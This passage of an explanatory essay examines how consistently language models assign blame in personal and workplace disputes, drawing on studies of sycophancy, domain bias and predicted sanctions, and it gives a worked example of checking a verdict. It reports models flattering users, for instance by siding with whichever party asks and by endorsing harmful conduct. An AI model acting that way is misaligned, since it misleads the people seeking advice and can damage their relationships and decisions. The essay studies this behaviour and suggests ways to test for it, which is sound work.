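In each comparison, *b* is the number of stories where only the second version gets a verdict of serious blame, *c* is the number where only the first does, and *n* is 200. The net difference and its approximate 95% confidence interval are:

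**(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n**

| First version → second version | Verdicts that differ | *b* | *c* | Net difference, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business → the same text again | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −3.9 to 3.9 |
| Business → reworded business | 36 | 19 | 17 | 1 | −4.9 to 6.9 |
| Business → relationship | 48 | 36 | 12 | 12 | 5.4 to 18.6 |

Changing the domain alters 24% of verdicts and rewording alters 18%, but the changes between domains mostly go in one direction. Three quarters of them are harsher on the relationship version, a net shift of 12 points. The changes from rewording almost cancel out, with a net shift of one point. Subtracting this leaves a gap of 11 points. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the gap's interval runs from about 2 to 20 points, so chance and ordinary rewording are unlikely to explain it.

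Viewpoint could still explain the gap. Suppose all the business stories are in the third person and all the relationship stories are in the first. The researcher rewrites the business stories in the first person, keeps the question and answer labels the same, and repeats the comparison. If *b* is now 34 and *c* is 12, the gap is 11 points, with an interval from 4.5 to 17.5, so viewpoint does not account for it. Once the researcher has also matched cues such as gender and the order of the facts, they can reasonably believe that the domain makes a difference. They can then ask whether a morally relevant fact justifies that difference.

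If *b* is instead 25 and *c* is 19, the gap is 3 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 9.5. The researcher should no longer attribute the original 12 points to the domain, but shouldn't call the model consistent either, because the data are still compatible with a gap of 9 points.

All of these intervals depend on having 200 different pairs of stories. Suppose the researcher had written only 10 pairs and reworded each one 20 times. The average gap might still be 12 points, but if the gaps had a standard deviation of 25 points across pairs, the 95% interval would run from about −6 to 30, which is too wide to support a claim about relationships in general.

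## Relying on models for advice about blame and fairness

Someone who asks a model for advice about a quarrel usually tells only their own side and may act on the first answer. With only one story, they can't measure how the model's verdicts change between domains, as a researcher could by writing 200 pairs of stories. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic examined about 639,000 conversations with its model Claude from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, the user wanted guidance on what they should do in their own life. Careers made up 26% of these requests and relationships 12%, and people often disagree about who is at fault in both areas.

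### Where each kind of inconsistency does harm

A change in the order of blame is harmful in every use because it makes the wrong person look more at fault. The harm from a level shift or a change of weights depends on how people use the answer.

Someone who asks for personal advice often wants to know which of two people behaved worse. A level shift does not affect that comparison. It matters more when someone asks whether a lie was bad enough to end a marriage, since a model that is harsher on couples than on colleagues could change what that person decides.

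Level shifts are a bigger problem for workplace complaints, because an employer may apply one scale of penalties to different kinds of cases. Suppose a blame score above 70 leads to dismissal, and a model scores security lapses 10 points higher than equally serious accounting errors. An engineer could then lose their job for something that would get an accountant a warning. A change of weights could be just as unfair. If the model gives intent little weight in security cases, an engineer who opened an infected file by mistake might get the same penalty as one who leaked passwords on purpose. The employer should also ask about blame and penalties separately, since models in the kidney study held patients responsible without treating them accordingly.

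In mediation, a level shift mostly cancels out because it affects both sides of the dispute, but a change of weights can favour one side. For example, if one brother deliberately broke a cheap vase and the other carelessly flooded the house, a model that gives intent too little weight in family disputes will favour the first brother.

Content moderators, like employers, may apply one threshold to many kinds of cases. If a model scores insults between ex-partners more harshly than equally nasty insults between football fans, a site will delete more of those between ex-partners.

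Developers also use models to grade other models. If a grader only has to pick the better of two answers about the same story, being uniformly stricter about that story's subject has no effect on its choice. But when it scores answers about many subjects separately, a grader that is stricter about relationships will make the model under test look worse on that subject.

### Flattery and the subject of the question

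The most direct threat to consistent advice is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. A sycophantic model may blame Peter when Alex asks about their broken agreement, and Alex when Peter asks. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that a model can side with both of them only by making inconsistent moral judgements.

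Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Anthropic attributes this partly to pressure from users, who pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of others. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

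However, more frequent pushback explains very little of the gap. Six more conversations in every hundred had pushback, and the risk of sycophancy was 9 percentage points higher in conversations with pushback, which adds only about half a percentage point. One-sided stories probably matter more, or pushback may have a stronger effect when the subject is a relationship. Part of the gap could also come from the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, if it was stricter about relationships. Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of its grades by hand.

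Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, also found that sycophancy varied by topic. They tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. Sycophantic failures were most common in scenarios about family and friends and least common in those about science and technology. Overall failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are higher than in ordinary use because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and kept the harder one where they could.

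People's advice varies by subject too. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier test of sycophancy, found that both people and models offered the most emotional validation on questions about romantic relationships. Some of that validation is appropriate, because comforting someone after a break-up does not require blaming their former partner.

### What flattery does to the person asking

The best-known evidence on the effects comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first found that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

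They also found that the models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 "Am I the Asshole?" posts where the forum had blamed the poster. Because the sample contained no posts where the forum had excused the poster, every disagreement with the forum counted as sycophancy. A model that made random mistakes in both directions would also have looked sycophantic.

Three experiments then tested the effect on 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people would say they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower participants who received approval scored on seven-point scales than those who received disapproval.

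| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect also appeared in people's messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Neither a warmer tone nor the label "AI" significantly changed these effects. Approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the effects.

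The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval. But without such a group, the gap might arise because disapproval makes people more contrite rather than because approval makes them more stubborn. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

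Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who got no advice, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but people who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used it than if they had not. A chatbot instructed to flatter more weakened this effect, but did not push people significantly further apart than having no chat. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had expected AI advice to drive people apart.

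This result may not carry over to quarrels. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped by supplying information, and opinions moved closer together when it stated more objective facts. A chatbot has a good deal of information about investing, but its information about a user's husband comes from the user. It is therefore less able to correct the user, so flattery could do more damage in a quarrel than in the 30 decisions.

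### Expecting more punishment than people do

People also ask models how others will react to something they have done. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Beyond Right and Wrong* with NormReact, a set of 450 everyday violations of social norms, such as wearing a friend's underwear. They asked 871 Americans and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, what observers would feel and do, and what those observers should do. The observers were either family and close friends, coworkers and acquaintances, or strangers.

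The human raters expected restraint, especially from strangers. Only 22% expected close friends and family to do nothing, compared with 38% for coworkers and acquaintances and 60% for strangers. The models too often predicted gossip or a verbal confrontation. When asked what observers *should* do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. Most of the commercial models rated the wrongness of the acts much as people did, so they differed from people mainly in the reactions they expected.

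Agreement with people fell as social distance grew. For predictions of whether observers would impose a sanction, the models' average F1 score was .80 for close ties, .70 for weaker ones and .48 for strangers, although another passage in the paper gives .69 and .56 for the first two groups. F1 combines the share of predicted sanctions that were correct (*p*) with the share of actual sanctions that the model predicted (*r*):

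**F1 = 2pr ÷ (p + r)**

F1 drops when sanctions become rarer, so the fall in the models' scores may not reflect a growing misunderstanding of strangers. If people expect sanctions in about 78%, 62% and 40% of cases, a program that always predicts a sanction would score roughly .88, .77 and .57. Its score falls almost as much as the models' scores did, although it treats friends and strangers alike. These scores are only estimates, because Rai and colleagues compared the models with the majority answer for each scenario. The estimates suggest that the models mainly failed to expect more restraint from strangers.

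A user who relies on such predictions might hide a mistake from colleagues who would not have minded it. A mediator might warn one side about anger that the other does not feel, and a moderator might remove posts that most readers would tolerate. Rai and colleagues measured none of these effects and studied only American norms.

### Reasons to rely on models anyway

One argument for using models is that people are inconsistent too. The jurors in Sunstein and colleagues' study changed their judgements when they had to compare different kinds of harm, and Rai and colleagues' raters agreed only moderately with one another. In *FIGS*, the model that graded the conversations agreed with human labels at least as well as the human graders agreed with each other. On a form of kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, the model scored 0.75 on one set of conversations and 0.63 on another. The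 human graders scored 0.60 on the first set.

This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but a model's errors may still do more harm than a person's. A friend with odd views about marriage misleads only a few people, while a popular model can repeat the same error to millions. Overall agreement can also hide a poor record in one domain.

Models give repeatable verdicts, but this can be misleading because different models often disagree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, had seven models judge 10,826 posts from "Am I the Asshole?". On an agreement measure similar to kappa, Claude Haiku's repeated verdicts scored 0.89 and GPT-4's scored 0.85, but no two models scored above 0.33 with each other. Llama 2 blamed the poster alone in 79% of cases, and Mistral did so in 6%. When one poster had refused to buy emergency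 contraception for a sister with social anxiety, the models gave four different verdicts.

That disagreement makes it useful to consult a second model. Although individual models often disagreed, the more of them blamed the poster, the larger the share of forum users who did too, so asking several models gives a user a rough idea of how forum users would judge the poster. Forum users can be wrong, however, and all seven models are now obsolete.

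Readers often rate model advice highly, but this may mean only that they liked the verdict. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it. Some called a flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". People do not want unlimited flattery, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful than the ordinary one. They do not simply prefer machines either. When Cheng and colleagues labelled the same replies as human, readers rated their quality 0.64 points higher and the moral trustworthiness of their source 1.09 points higher.

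Models are also improving. In Anthropic's tests on difficult past conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when discussing relationships. Many things changed between the two versions, so Anthropic cannot tell how much of the improvement came from training on such conversations.

### Checking a verdict in a workplace dispute

Pulipaka and colleagues describe a team leader who suspects a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. Suppose the leader is Dana and the colleague is Omar. Omar promised to finish a proposal by Friday, and on Wednesday Dana gave him two other urgent jobs. He delivered the proposal on Monday without warning anyone it would be late, and the company lost a $40,000 order. Dana asks a model how much Omar is to blame.

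Before asking for a verdict, Dana should ask the model what Omar intended, whether he was under pressure, what he knew, what he could have done and what he owed the team. Omar knew he would be late and could have told someone, but the extra work may have made the deadline impossible. Nothing in these facts shows that he meant to miss it. If the model calls the delay deliberate, Dana can see that the evidence doesn't support that.

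Models often settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous situation. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked three older models about situations such as a supervisor who had suddenly turned cold. Only 9 of the 72 answers left the ambiguity open, and all 18 answers about workplaces recommended an action that assumed one interpretation. A single researcher coded the answers. Asking a model to list the factors behind its verdict gives the user separate claims to check, but it does not guarantee a better verdict, since asking for an explanation first can change the answer.

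Next, she should swap the parties. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote both sides' accounts of 60 disputes and changed only which account the user called "my side". This shifted GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.34 logits (units of log-odds), enough to turn a 1% chance of siding with someone into a 99% chance.

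Telling the model not to flatter is a poor substitute. In the same experiment, that instruction made GPT-4.1 biased *against* the user. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a prompt stressing accuracy cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised its failures to respond properly to users' feelings from 5.5% to 41.8%. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly warns that models trained to push back may criticise users who did nothing wrong. Dana would do better to give both accounts in full and call the parties "Person D" and "Person Q", as Christian and Mazor did to hide which one was the user.

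Each version needs a new conversation. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on romantic advice and found that the gap between answers to the original and reversed perspectives widened in follow-up messages.

Dana can also retell the case in another domain. In her version, Omar promises to book a house for a group holiday by Friday, and Dana asks him on Wednesday to run two urgent errands for the group. He books late without telling anyone, and the friends lose a deposit, which hurts them as much as losing the order hurt the company. The blame scores below, out of 100, are invented.

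| Version | Omar | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Work, with Dana as "me" | 80 | 20 |
| Work, with Omar as "me" | 40 | 60 |
| Work, with neutral labels | 60 | 45 |
| The same neutral text again | 58 | 46 |
| Holiday, with neutral labels | 50 | 35 |

The first two rows differ on who is more to blame, so Dana should ignore both. With neutral labels, the model rates Omar more at fault in both versions. Both scores are about 10 points lower in the holiday story, a drop much larger than the difference between the two identical runs. The drop may be justified, because Omar is paid to meet deadlines and Dana is paid to share out the work, while friends have neither duty. It would matter if the company disciplined anyone with a score above 55, since Omar's score is above 55 only in the work story. One retelling is weak evidence of how the model treats work and friendship in general.

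Dana could also run a quick test by changing the answer format. She could ask who was more at fault, without requesting scores, and then ask an open question about what went wrong. If the model now blames neither of them, the 15-point gap is not a sound basis for a formal complaint. If it still blames Omar slightly more, she has grounds for a factual letter about the delay and the missing warning, but not for accusing him of sabotage or demanding his dismissal.

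An employer who wants to use a model for many complaints should test it on workplace complaints, including matched cases from different departments. The test should use the same application the staff use, because *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* found that a model's sycophancy can differ between its app and the programming interface that researchers often use. The test should also include long and emotional conversations, because 94% of the sycophantic failures in *FIGS* came after the first reply, and *SyPS* (2026) found that models respond to signs of confidence, distress or a wish for approval that a neutral test question lacks. Published rankings are a poor substitute for this testing, since one benchmark rated Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models and another rated it the least.
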